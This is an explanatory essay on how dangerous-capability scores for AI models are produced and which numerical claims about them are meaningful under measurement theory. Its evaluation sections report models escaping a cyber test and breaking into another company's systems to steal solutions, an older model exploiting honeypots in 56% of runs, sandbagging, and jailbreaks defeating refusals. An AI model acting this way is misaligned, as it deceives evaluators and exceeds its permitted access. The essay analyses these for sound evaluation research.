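# Dangerous-capability scores: which numerical claims are meaningful, and which abilities testing may miss

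## How a dangerous-capability score is produced

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm. Developers and government institutes run these evaluations and act on the results. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated its new model Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level none of its earlier models had reached, and reserved the model's most advanced hacking abilities for a group of testers. As part of the evidence, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks.

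Too low a rating would have left a dangerous tool unguarded, while one that was too high would have interfered with honest work. Even a correct rating can interfere to some degree. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) relayed OpenAI's warning that the new safeguards may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

### The model and the software around it

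A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of one. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. This loop produces both chat replies and computer code. The text that a user or evaluator supplies at the start is called the prompt.

Developers train a model on a huge body of text by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples or rewards. Fine-tuning is one way developers get a model to answer questions politely and to decline some of them. A safety refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request that its developer considers harmful.

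A model alone only produces text. To let it act, engineers wrap it in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it on a computer and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. People usually call the combination an agent.

### From a harm to a test

Evaluators start by naming a harm and someone who might cause it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts an impressive skill as a dangerous capability only when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm. For example, a good explanation of uranium enrichment is little help to a novice without centrifuges, but may help a state that already has them a good deal. An evaluator therefore has to say which of them the test is about and which bottleneck the model might remove.

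OpenAI defines its Critical threshold for cybersecurity in words. A model meets it if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. A model also meets it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets, given only a high-level goal. This definition leaves almost no role for a human attacker. By contrast, when OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, its High threshold for biology depended on whether a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm.

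Evaluators can't safely test for these harms directly, so they choose a proxy task that they hope will stand in for the harm. Sometimes the two clearly differ, as with ExploitBench, which uses known flaws, while the Critical definition concerns unknown ones. OpenAI also worried about contamination, meaning that a model might have already seen the test material in training, so it built a second set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported, which is much closer to what the definition describes.

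Biological proxies are further removed from the harm. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test by the firm Sequitur Research, in which a model worked through a simulated laboratory procedure on three benign stand-in organisms. It is unclear how well such a result carries over to a real laboratory, and there is some evidence for caution. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model were more likely than people with only the internet to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found that access to a model had no significant effect on whether participants completed the multistage work.

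*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a general difficulty with such scores. If a model correctly answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set, one can predict a similar result on further questions from that set, but not on real attacks, because they are not drawn from it.

### Getting the model's best performance

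Once the task is fixed, the evaluators try to get the best performance out of the model, a process called elicitation that is partly a craft. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, lists the usual techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*: prompting the model to break a problem into parts, giving it tools such as a command line or the internet, generating several answers and keeping the best, using scaffolds, and having several copies of the model criticise one another's work. AISI cites research estimating that such techniques improve performance about as much as using five to twenty times more computing in training. An evaluator who types in the question and records the first reply may therefore see performance far below what a patient attacker would get.

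Refusals can also hide what a model is able to do. On OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for disallowed cyber help. A version that refused that often in a capability test could score below 10%, and the score would reveal almost nothing about its skill. Evaluators therefore prefer versions that do not refuse: a copy from before safety training, a copy fine-tuned to comply, or one with looser restrictions. OpenAI chose looser restrictions, and its published Astra results come from the configuration it plans to offer for defensive security work, not the default product.

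Testing the unrestricted version matters even though the public never gets it, because safeguards fail. Someone may find a new jailbreak, or steal the weights and train the refusals away. Barnett and Thiergart add that a test for misuse works only if the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding what the model can do, and access to a version without safety training is one of the few advantages evaluators can have. That advantage disappears if the weights leak, so any safety argument that depends on it also depends on the developer's security.

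### From transcripts to a decision

The test produces transcripts, which a person or an automated grader then has to score. In cybersecurity a program can often do this, because an attack either runs a command on the target machine or fails to. Automated grading can still go wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a cyber evaluation and, according to CSIS, broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to get the test solutions. A grader that checked only final answers would have marked the stolen ones correct.

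In biology, people do much of the grading, and they give several kinds of grades. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a newsletter commentary by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams worked on biological problems with its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders rated the teams' reports for feasibility, among other things, and no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10. They also estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. In OpenAI's Bio-Probe test, which Turner describes, the model instead states the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis, and the evaluators know the unpublished result.

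Next the evaluators combine the grades. For pass-or-fail tasks they usually report the share of passes. For ratings they may form a composite, which can obscure a low rating on one criterion. The top report in Anthropic's exercise had the best composite score, but its feasibility rating was no higher than 3. OpenAI avoids this problem on one biology test, EUREKA-Bench, by grading a new method's accuracy separately from its novelty. Whether it is valid to average ratings out of ten depends on what kind of scale they form.

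The final element is the threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model at the High level until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. The definition of Critical contains no percentage, so Astra's 100% on known flaws could not satisfy it. OpenAI also relied on experts who tested the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where Astra found unknown flaws and chained them into complete break-ins. The decision therefore rested on both the score and considerable judgement about how much the score showed.

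A developer can also deliberately treat a model as having reached a capability level before the evidence is conclusive. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said only that it could not rule out the Critical level, but it was already pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It had likewise treated GPT-5 as High in biology without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice in the way the definition of High describes.

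The output is a category, whatever form the evidence takes. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that, of two models launched together in November, GPT-6.2 Astra was rated High for AI self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol was rated below High. Outsiders often cannot tell where the threshold for a category is. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, its second threshold for chemical and biological weapons. thezvi agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have changed it. The complaint seems fair, because a score can inform the decision but not constrain it if nobody can say in advance which result would trigger the safeguards.

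### Capability and propensity

Everything so far concerns capability, which is what a model can do. Propensity is what it tends to do when it is free to choose. The two can move in opposite directions, as OpenAI's tests of Astra show. The company took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the evaluation that its agents were running when they attacked Hugging Face, and added "honeypots", which are tempting chances to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Astra never took these chances, although it is a better hacker than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which took them in 56% of tests when run without its production safeguards.

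Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* (2026) gives a similar pair of figures for a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. The model completed 95% of its tasks in a test against common business software, and it stayed within its permitted bounds 99.93% of the time in a honeypot test. The 95% figure helps indicate how much damage the model could do if misused, while the 99.93% figure helps indicate whether it would exceed its bounds without being asked to. Neither figure measures how well the model's refusals would stop a criminal who asks for an attack. CSIS makes the same point more generally, saying that a model can be dangerous while doing exactly what its user wants.

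In practice, a model's propensities affect its capability scores. Refusing a task lowers the score, and so does sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms on a capability test. Sandbagging is harder to notice because it looks like ordinary failure. Barnett and Thiergart argue that honeypots can expose bad behaviour but cannot establish that a model behaves well, since it might recognise the test and act differently elsewhere. Astra's clean record is therefore stronger evidence about its behaviour in those tests than about its behaviour outside them.

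### One model, ten tasks

A score can depend heavily on the evaluators' choices. Suppose a model faces ten tasks, each a small program with a hidden flaw, and passes a task if its attack works. The evaluators first run it once per task without tools. Then they give it a command line and five attempts at each task. The second score could be higher even though the model's weights haven't changed.

| Tasks | No tools, single attempt | With tools, first attempt | With tools, successes in five attempts |
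|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | pass | pass | 5 each |
| 3 | fail | pass | 5 |
| 4 | fail | pass | 4 |
| 5 | fail | pass | 3 |
| 6 | fail | fail | 2 |
| 7 and 8 | fail | fail | 1 each |
| 9 and 10 | fail | fail | 0 each |

Without tools, the model solves 2 of 10 tasks, or 20%. With tools, it solves 50% on the first attempt. If the evaluators allow five attempts per task and count a task as solved when any attempt works, the score is 80%. If they require all five attempts to work, the same fifty transcripts give 30%. If a company had promised stronger safeguards at 60%, only the 80% result would trigger them.

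All four are legitimate. An attacker who can test an attack in private and try again needs only one success, so the 80% is the relevant figure for that threat. An attacker who gets a single chance at a live target needs reliability, which the stricter rule comes closer to measuring. The percentage is hard to interpret if a report omits the protocol, which is the full set of test conditions: tasks, prompts, tools, token budget (how much text the model may read and write in one attempt), number of attempts and scoring rule.

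Real models' scores have changed by more than this. Barnett and Thiergart describe an early case involving GPT-4 Turbo, a model since surpassed. The test covered buffer overflows, flaws in which a program writes past the memory set aside for it. The model exploited 5% of them in the original evaluation. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% in several.

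A single score, such as the 20%, leaves three questions open: which claims about the number are meaningful, whether the model can do more than it showed, and how much the result depends on the protocol. Going from 20% to 80% means the model solved four times as many of these ten tasks, but it is far from obvious that it has four times the hacking ability or poses four times the danger. The model could do more than the 20% run showed, since it solved six of the eight tasks it had failed once it had tools and repeated attempts. The abilities to solve those six were latent capabilities, which a model does not show under one protocol but would show under another within a stated set of methods and costs. The abilities needed for tasks 9 and 10 might also be latent, or the model might lack them, and the table doesn't show which. Evaluators use the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between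 a score and the best score reachable within a stated set of methods and costs. For the run without tools, the gap is 60 percentage points if the methods are limited to a command line and five attempts, and it could be wider with fifty attempts.

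## When a numerical statement is meaningful

Someone could use the same two scores to claim that one model solved four times as many tasks as another, or that it is four times as good at hacking. The second claim requires the scores to reflect much more about the world than the first, and the representational theory of measurement is a way to work out how much more.

The theory grew out of a dispute over whether psychologists could measure human sensation. The British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee on the question in 1932, and its 19 members were still divided when they issued their final report in 1940. One member argued that a law relating sensation to stimulus is meaningless until someone explains what adding sensations means. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, answered that there are several kinds of measurement and that not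 all of them depend on physical addition. A later handbook chapter, *Representational Measurement Theory*, presents the mathematical work that followed as partly a reply to people who had concluded that sound psychological measurement was impossible. AI evaluators are in much the same position as the psychologists, because they cannot physically add one model's hacking ability to another's.

### From an ordering to numbers

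The theory begins with objects and something one can observe about them. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, uses rigid rods. Lay two rods side by side with their left ends level and see which reaches further. Doing this for every pair puts the rods in order of length without any numbers. Then give each rod x a number M(x), chosen so that

M(x) ≥ M(y) exactly when x is not shorter than y.

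Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, call the rods and their observed relations an empirical relational system. The mapping M is a homomorphism, meaning it matches each observed relation with a relation between numbers. Anyone who claims to measure something must show that such a mapping exists, and Suppes and Zinnes call this the representation problem.

To order AI models by capability, if model A is at least as capable as B, and B is at least as capable as C, then A must be at least as capable as C. Any two models must also be comparable, and this condition is more likely to fail. Suppose A can successfully attack browsers that B cannot, while B can successfully attack operating systems that A cannot. Which model is the more capable hacker then depends on how much weight someone gives each kind of target. Counting solved tasks produces an ordering only because it gives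 every task the same weight.

Even a good ordering can be represented by many different sets of numbers. Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, shows this with a person who ranks some items by preference. The first item gets any positive number r. The second gets r + 1/2 if the person prefers it to the first, and r/2 otherwise. An item that falls between those two gets the average of their numbers. The resulting numbers preserve the ranking, but so would any others in the same order, and the gaps between the numbers don't measure how strong the preferences are.

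One can also place two rods end to end and find a third that is as long as the pair. If the numbers must reflect this too, so that the joined pair gets the sum of the two rods' numbers, we can choose only the unit. Suppes and Zinnes use the term "uniqueness problem" for working out how much choice remains, and the answer determines the type of scale.

### Scales and their admissible transformations

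An admissible transformation replaces one acceptable set of numbers with another that represents the same facts equally well. Stevens classified scales by the transformations they allow. The fewer transformations a scale allows, the more we can conclude from its numbers.

On a nominal scale, the numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts, and any replacement that keeps different labels different is admissible. An ordinal scale fixes only order, so its admissible transformations are the strictly increasing functions, those for which x < y always gives φ(x) < φ(y). The Mohs hardness scale, which ranks minerals by which ones scratch which, is ordinal. An interval scale allows only φ(x) = αx + β, with α > 0, which sets a new unit and a new zero, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

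A ratio scale has a true zero, so the only transformations it allows are of the form φ(x) = αx, as in converting pounds to kilograms. An absolute scale allows no change, so φ(x) = x. Suppes and Zinnes give counting as their example of an absolute scale, although Stevens had classed it as a ratio scale.

Their examples concern the novelist Stendhal's weight. The claim that he weighed 150 on 2 September 1839 has no clear meaning without a unit, but the claim that he weighed 1.42 times as much as Jane Austen needs no unit, because changing from pounds to kilograms multiplies both weights by the same factor.

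### The invariance criterion

Suppes turned this observation into a general test in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness and Three-Valued Logic*, and Hand adopts the version that Adams, Fagot and Robinson published in 1965. Let f be an acceptable assignment of numbers to the objects a₁, …, aₙ, and let S be a statement about those numbers. The statement is meaningful on that scale if, for every acceptable f and every admissible transformation φ,

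S(f(a₁), …, f(aₙ)) is true exactly when S(φ(f(a₁)), …, φ(f(aₙ))) is true.

Temperature shows how the test works. A day at 20°C seems twice as hot as a day at 10°C, but in Fahrenheit the figures are 68 and 50, and the ratio drops to 1.36. The added constant β spoils it. Ratios of differences survive, because β cancels in the subtraction and α cancels in the division:

(φ(x) − φ(y)) / (φ(z) − φ(w)) = (x − y) / (z − w).

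A rise from 20°C to 40°C is twice the rise from 10°C to 20°C, whether we measure in Celsius or Fahrenheit. We can use the same reasoning to tell which common claims about capability scores are meaningful.

| Statement | Weakest scale that supports it | What goes wrong on a weaker scale |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B are in the same category" | nominal | there is no weaker scale |
| "A beats B", "A is above the threshold" | ordinal | swapping two labels reverses the claim |
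| "The gain was larger" | interval | scores of 1, 4 and 6 show gains of 3 and then 2, but squaring the scores makes the gains 15 and 20 |
| "A has the higher mean" | interval | an order-preserving relabelling can reverse the claim |
| "Twice as capable" | ratio | adding 10 to scores of 20 and 10 turns a ratio of 2 into 1.5 |
| "A solved eight tasks" | absolute | multiplying by ten turns eight into eighty |

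OpenAI's capability levels are ordinal on this classification. One can tell from them that Astra reached a higher level in cybersecurity than its predecessors, but not whether the step up to Critical was larger than the earlier step up to High.

The scale type depends on what the numbers are supposed to represent, so the numbers alone don't determine it. In an example Hand passes on, a researcher measures an animal's hunger by how much it eats. The amount eaten has a true zero and equal units, so one animal can eat twice as much as another. But the logarithm of that amount would be just as good an index of hunger, so the amount is at best an ordinal measure of hunger. Similarly, a count of solved tasks has a true zero and equal units when the claim is about those tasks, but it may be only an ordinal measure of hacking ability.

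Unlike a change of scale, a change of protocol can reverse which model scores higher. The model with the ten tasks scored 20% under one protocol and 80% under the other. Suppose a second model scored 40% and 60%. It would lead under the first protocol and trail under the second. Increasing functions preserve order, so the two sets of scores can't be the same measurement in different units. The protocols measure different things, and someone has to decide which of those things matters.

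### A danger rubric with four grades

Graders might mark a model's answers from 1 (harmless) to 4 (severely dangerous). If model A's three answers get 1, 1 and 4, and model B's get 1, 2 and 2, the mean is 2 for A and 1.67 for B, so A looks more dangerous.

If the graders have only ranked the answers, any four numbers in increasing order would serve as well as the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4. Suppose we relabel the grades as 1, 3, 3.5 and 4, which keeps their order. A's answers still get 1, 1 and 4, with a mean of 2, but B's now get 1, 3 and 3, with a mean of 2.33. B now looks more dangerous, although the answers and the graders' rankings are the same. Comparing medians avoids this problem here, because B has the higher median under both labellings, 2 against 1 and then 3 against 1.

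The comparison of means depends on where grade 2 falls between the lowest and highest grades. Hand describes a clinical trial with four ordered categories, in which one can explore every admissible relabelling by fixing the lowest category at 0 and the highest at 1 and letting the middle two vary between them. On the danger rubric, let t be the position of grade 2 on the same 0-to-1 scale. A's grades then add up to 1 and B's to 2t, so A has the higher mean whenever t is below one half. The original labels put t at one third, and the new ones put it at two thirds. Reporting that A has the higher mean therefore assumes that going from grade 1 to grade 2 covers less than half the distance from harmless to severely dangerous. That assumption may well be right, but it is a judgement about harm and needs justification.

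Comparing means is sometimes safe. If a third model, C, gets grades 1, 2 and 4, its mean is higher than B's under every order-preserving relabelling, because C has at least as many answers as B at or above each grade, and more at grade 4. Statisticians call this relationship stochastic dominance. Neither A nor B dominates the other, since B has more answers at grade 2 or above, but only A has one at grade 4.

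The median isn't automatically the right summary for a danger test, either. Comparing the highest grades also gives the same result under every relabelling, and by that measure A is worse, 4 against 2. Both comparisons are invariant, so the choice between them depends on whether the attacker can try again, as it did with the hacking tasks.

The statement that no report in Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 exercise scored above 3 for feasibility is sound because it uses only the order of the ratings. Comparisons of composite ratings are harder to defend. If each criterion is merely ordinal, its ratings can be replaced with any other numbers in the same order, and doing this separately for each criterion can change which report has the higher composite. One report therefore reliably ranks above another only if it scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. The exercise's estimates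 of working time avoid this problem because days have a true zero, though twice as many days does not mean twice the danger.

### Do statistics need a theory of scales?

Stevens drew a rule from his classification: medians and percentiles suit ordinal data, while means and standard deviations require an interval scale. Statisticians have argued about the rule ever since. In *Measured Inference*, Mayo-Wilson (2025) calls those who enforce it "measurement bureaucrats" and those who reject it "statistical libertarians".

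The best-known argument against restricting statistics by scale type is a story Frederic Lord published in 1953. It uses football numbers, which Stevens had given as an example of a nominal scale. In the story, a team complains that its shirt numbers are too low, and a statistician averages them to test whether they could have come from a random draw. The calculation is sound because a statistical test makes assumptions about how the numbers are distributed, not about what they represent.

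Hand replies that calculating a statistic and interpreting it have different requirements. In Lord's story, the complaint is about the numerals themselves, so they don't need to represent anything else. The same average would not support the conclusion that a team with low numbers plays worse football. Similarly, the mean grade of 2 for model A correctly describes the digits that graders wrote down, but readers can go wrong if they treat it as a fact about how dangerous the model is.

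The libertarians also argue that forbidden statistics often yield useful results, as Velleman and Wilkinson wrote in 1993. Stevens himself had conceded this. He thought a ban would serve no good purpose and asked only for caution, since a mean taken on an ordinal scale is in error to the extent that the steps are unequal. Hand agrees that any method is acceptable when searching for patterns, but he points out that a pattern which exists under only one arbitrary labelling is unlikely to be of interest.

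Operationalists reject the theory's starting point. They define an attribute as whatever a specified procedure yields, so "mean danger grade" is the number that this rubric and these graders produce. The labels are part of the procedure, so changing them changes what is measured. Hand considers this legitimate where everyone follows the same procedure and the results predict something. A developer that took this view would still need to show that the mean grade predicts, say, how far novices get in a laboratory.

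Mayo-Wilson agrees partly with each camp. In his example, a chief executive asks 50 employees to rate their satisfaction with the company's sexual harassment policies from 1 to 7. Men average 3.2 and women 2.1, and the difference is significant on a standard test. The libertarians are right that the two sets of responses differ. But the bureaucrats are right that it takes further assumptions to conclude that men's and women's attitudes differ, or that dissatisfied women will leave the company, because these research hypotheses go beyond the survey.

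He borrows a second case from the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus. Two groups memorise letters, and one group's recall rate falls faster than the other's. That group isn't necessarily forgetting faster, because if recall rises with memory strength along a curve rather than a straight line, memory strength could be falling faster in the other group. Claims about AI can go wrong in the same way. If a scaffold lifts one model from 20% to 50% and another from 70% to 90%, the first gains more percentage points, but the second's ability may have increased more, because going from 70% to 90% might take a much larger increase in ability than going from 20% to 50%.

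Mayo-Wilson then states when the step from score to attribute is mathematically valid. It is enough that the claim about the attribute is meaningful and that the score is a permissible scale for that attribute. For Loftus's groups, this means that memory strength has an interval scale and that recall rate is a linear function of it. The step can also be valid when these conditions don't hold. If every runner on one team finishes ahead of every runner on another, the first team has the faster average time, even though finishing places are only ranks. I find this the most useful position for capability scores, because evaluators can compute whatever they like but must then defend the step from score to attribute.

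### Invariance and quantity

A statement may pass the invariance test and still lack meaning. Weitzenhoffer proposed in 1951 that a relationship is meaningful only if people could, in principle, express it through the observed relations alone, without numbers. Adams, Fagot and Robinson suspected that this was the more fundamental requirement. The two tests can give different results. Model C has a higher mean than B under every relabelling, so that comparison is invariant, but graders have no operation for adding one danger grade to another, so a mean grade has no meaning on the stricter test. Hand replies that statements about groups need not reduce to relations between single objects. One can read "C has the higher mean under every relabelling" as defining what it means for one set of answers to be worse than another.

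Joel Michell raises a more basic objection. On the view he defends, which Hand summarises, to measure an attribute is to discover how much of it something has. This makes sense only if the attribute is quantitative, meaning that it comes in amounts that are ordered and can be added. Whether an attribute is quantitative is a scientific hypothesis like any other. It might be possible to rank models by danger or hacking skill even though neither comes in amounts. A numerical score doesn't settle the question, because a rubric produces numbers whether or not the attribute is quantitative.

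Evidence that an attribute is quantitative can be less direct than laying rods end to end. Physicists treat temperature as a quantity even though temperatures do not add when two objects are put together. In 1964 Luce and Tukey showed that orderings alone can sometimes support an interval scale. Their method, conjoint measurement, applies when two factors jointly determine an outcome and, roughly speaking, do not interact. If model strength and task difficulty jointly determined success in this way, the pattern of successes could show that strength has an interval scale. Latent-trait models, which infer an underlying ability from results on many tasks, rely on a related idea. Evaluators could therefore meet Michell's demand in principle, but a single percentage or a mean grade does not meet it.

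### Meaningful, true and valid

A meaningful statement can be false. For the danger rubric, "A has the higher median" is false under every admissible labelling, and it is meaningful because its truth value is the same under all of them. Invariance also does not correct for careless grading or small samples. With only three answers per model, one more answer from each could change which model has the higher median.

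A true and meaningful statement can still be about the wrong thing. The length of a model's reply in words has a true zero and equal units, so one reply can be exactly twice as long as another, but length is almost no help in judging which is more dangerous. A score is valid if it reflects the attribute that people want to know about. Astra's 100% on known software flaws was meaningful, but it was not a valid measure of the skill with unknown flaws that defines the Critical level. Hand warns about precise proxies in general, citing school league tables, which can distort the aims they are meant to serve once people manage by them.

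Validity also depends on what evaluators think a capability is. *Position* (2025) argues that AI evaluations should rest on an explicit theory of capability, and recommends that evaluators state what a higher score should mean. A score might be average performance on a set of questions, or an estimate of which underlying skills a model has mastered. These two kinds of score are not directly comparable, even when both are reported as percentages.

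*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that a human baseline becomes much less useful when a harder benchmark replaces the one people took. Even large international school surveys underrepresent the world's variety in education, so "human-level" may describe a fairly narrow group of people. "The model beat the median human" is a meaningful ordinal claim, but its importance depends on which people were tested.

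### A measurement theory for AI

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) proposes applying measurement theory to AI evaluation. Among other things, it suggests that evaluators state four things with every measurement claim: the objects and their observed relations, the number system, the mapping between them, and the transformations that preserve the claim's meaning.

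The declaration is easy to complete for the claim that one run solved "four times as many tasks" as another on the ten hacking tasks. The objects are test runs, the observed relation is solving at least as many of the ten tasks, the mapping is a count, and the only admissible transformation is the identity. The claim "four times as capable" would require an observable relation between models that leaves only the unit open to choice, and counting solved tasks doesn't establish one.

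Perrier is cautious in his own examples, treating leaderboard positions as ordinal and reserving the interval scale for a hypothetical capability score from a latent-trait model. His ratio-scale examples are training time, energy consumption and parameter count, all of which describe a system's resources or size rather than what it can do.

The proposal is an extended abstract, and most of the work remains to be done. Perrier calls establishing the right scale type for each attribute a major theoretical challenge, and he proves no representation theorem for capability or danger. He also acknowledges that it may not be possible to rank models in a single order from less to more capable, since one model can be better at some tasks and worse at others. Further training, he adds, can change the property while someone is measuring it. He suggests partial or multi-dimensional orderings for such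 cases but doesn't work out how a developer would set a threshold on one.

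## Success rates and averages across tests

Most capability scores are percentages, and the claim that a model solved 60% of the tasks can be read in two ways. It can describe what happened on a fixed set of tasks under a fixed protocol, in which case it is a count, and any comparison of counts is meaningful. It can also be read as a measure of the model's ability. Scores read this way can at most rank models, as with the ten hacking tasks, unless we add assumptions about how ability produces success.

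*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a system that answers 15 of 20 questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone who infers from this that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook can check by asking it some. Inferring that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert takes far more evidence than 15 right answers, because mathematical reasoning is a construct, an attribute that nobody can observe directly.

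A more modest inference is that a model would do about as well on further tasks of the same kind. If it solves six of ten tasks drawn at random from a large pool, a standard 95% interval for its success rate on the whole pool runs from about 31% to 83%. More tasks would narrow the interval, but the Stanford AIMS Lab textbook chapter *Validity* points out that this precision doesn't support an inference to a construct such as coding ability. It gives the example of a coding test with very stable scores whose tasks came from a programming-tutorial site on which the top models had trained. The scores reflect memorised solutions, so adding a thousand tasks from that site would only measure memorisation more precisely.

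### How large is a gain?

Suppose one model's score rises from 50% to 60% and another's from 90% to 98%. The first gains more percentage points, 10 against 8. The order reverses if we use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

Going from 50% to 60% raises the odds from 1 to 1.5, a gain of 0.41 in log-odds. Going from 90% to 98% raises them from 9 to 49, a gain of 1.69. Log-odds always rise with the percentage, so scores have the same order on both scales, but the larger of two gains in percentage points can be the smaller in log-odds.

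Neither percentage points nor log-odds are the true scale of ability. Comparing gains in log-odds assumes something like a latent-trait model, in which each extra unit of ability adds a constant amount to the log-odds of solving a task. It may be easier to choose a scale by starting from the threat. Suppose one improvement raises an attack's success rate from 50% to 60% and another raises it from 90% to 98%. An attacker who launches a hundred attacks gets ten more successes from the first and eight more from the second. Someone who wants attacks to run unattended may care more about failures, which fall by a fifth in the first case and by four fifths in the second.

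Log-odds also magnify noise near the top of the scale. On a 50-task test, one extra failure lowers the log-odds by 0.71 when it takes the score from 98% to 96%, but by only 0.08 when it takes the score from 60% to 58%. A perfect score, such as Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, has infinite log-odds.

Percentages separate strong models poorly because their scores bunch together. On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that the top models' scores spanned one percentage point, while the standard error of a difference was about 3.4 points. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that prompt choice, contamination and incidental differences in protocol can matter as much as such small gaps. A forum post, *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, concludes that typical scores can loosely rank models and mark milestones, but are unreliable evidence that progress is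 slowing or that a new model is a major jump. That conclusion seems right for raw percentages.

### Apparent jumps in ability

Suppose an attack needs ten steps, each of which succeeds independently with probability p. The whole attack then succeeds with probability p¹⁰.

| Success rate per step | Success rate for the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
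| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model that improves steadily at each step will seem to become able to complete the attack rather suddenly. Its chance of completing the attack rises from 0.11 to 0.60 as its success rate per step, p, rises from 0.8 to 0.95. A small test makes the change look even sharper. With 20 such attacks to try, a model that succeeds at 70% per step will more likely than not complete none, and its evaluators might conclude that it lacks the ability.

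This arithmetic is central to a dispute about "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined these as abilities that larger models have and smaller models lack. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, GPT-3's scores stayed close to zero as training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, then jumped well above chance in the version with 13 billion parameters. The paper argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

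"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" suggests that scoring may be part of the explanation for sudden jumps in performance, since marking only the final answer can make small, compounding improvements look like a jump. On six of the tasks, the probability that small models assigned to the right answers rose with model size, even while their scores stayed near chance. But jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to mark, so the paper concludes that the explanation is incomplete at best.

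The following year, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned the suspicion into a testable theory in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They assumed that a model's chance p of getting one token right rises smoothly with its size. If an answer has L tokens and all must be right, accuracy is roughly p to the power L, which can rise sharply as the model grows. If graders instead count the tokens that need correcting, the expected count is roughly L(1 − p), which falls smoothly.

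GPT-3's arithmetic results fit the theory that sudden jumps in ability can come from the scoring method. As model size increased, scores jumped when only fully correct answers counted, but the same outputs showed steady improvement when scored by the number of wrong tokens. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced a jump in networks that reconstruct images, by counting only the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff.

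They did not claim that real jumps are impossible, and they acknowledged that errors on different tokens are not independent. Later work found jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and C-Eval, another exam. Performance rose sharply once models' prediction error in training fell below a certain point, whether the researchers measured accuracy, the probability of the right answer or the Brier score, which is the squared error of the model's probabilities.

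A continuous metric may not make performance predictable, either. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the difficulty to the wrong options in multiple-choice questions. On a science exam, the correlation between training computation and the log-probability of the right answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they measured the right answer's probability relative to the listed options, the correlation was that high for only about 40% of questions, because the probability of the wrong options also fluctuates as models grow. Switching to the Brier score did not restore the correlation.

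Chance in training can also cause jumps. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models on addition, varying only the random seed at each size. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could add longer numbers than they had trained on and a group that mostly could not. The first group's share grew gradually with size, but plotting one model per size could show a sudden jump. The split persisted under a continuous measure of error.

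They found a similar split on MMLU across 80 copies of a small language model, each retrained after its last layer was reset. Some copies scored near zero because they had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so this jump partly reflected learning the format rather than gaining knowledge.

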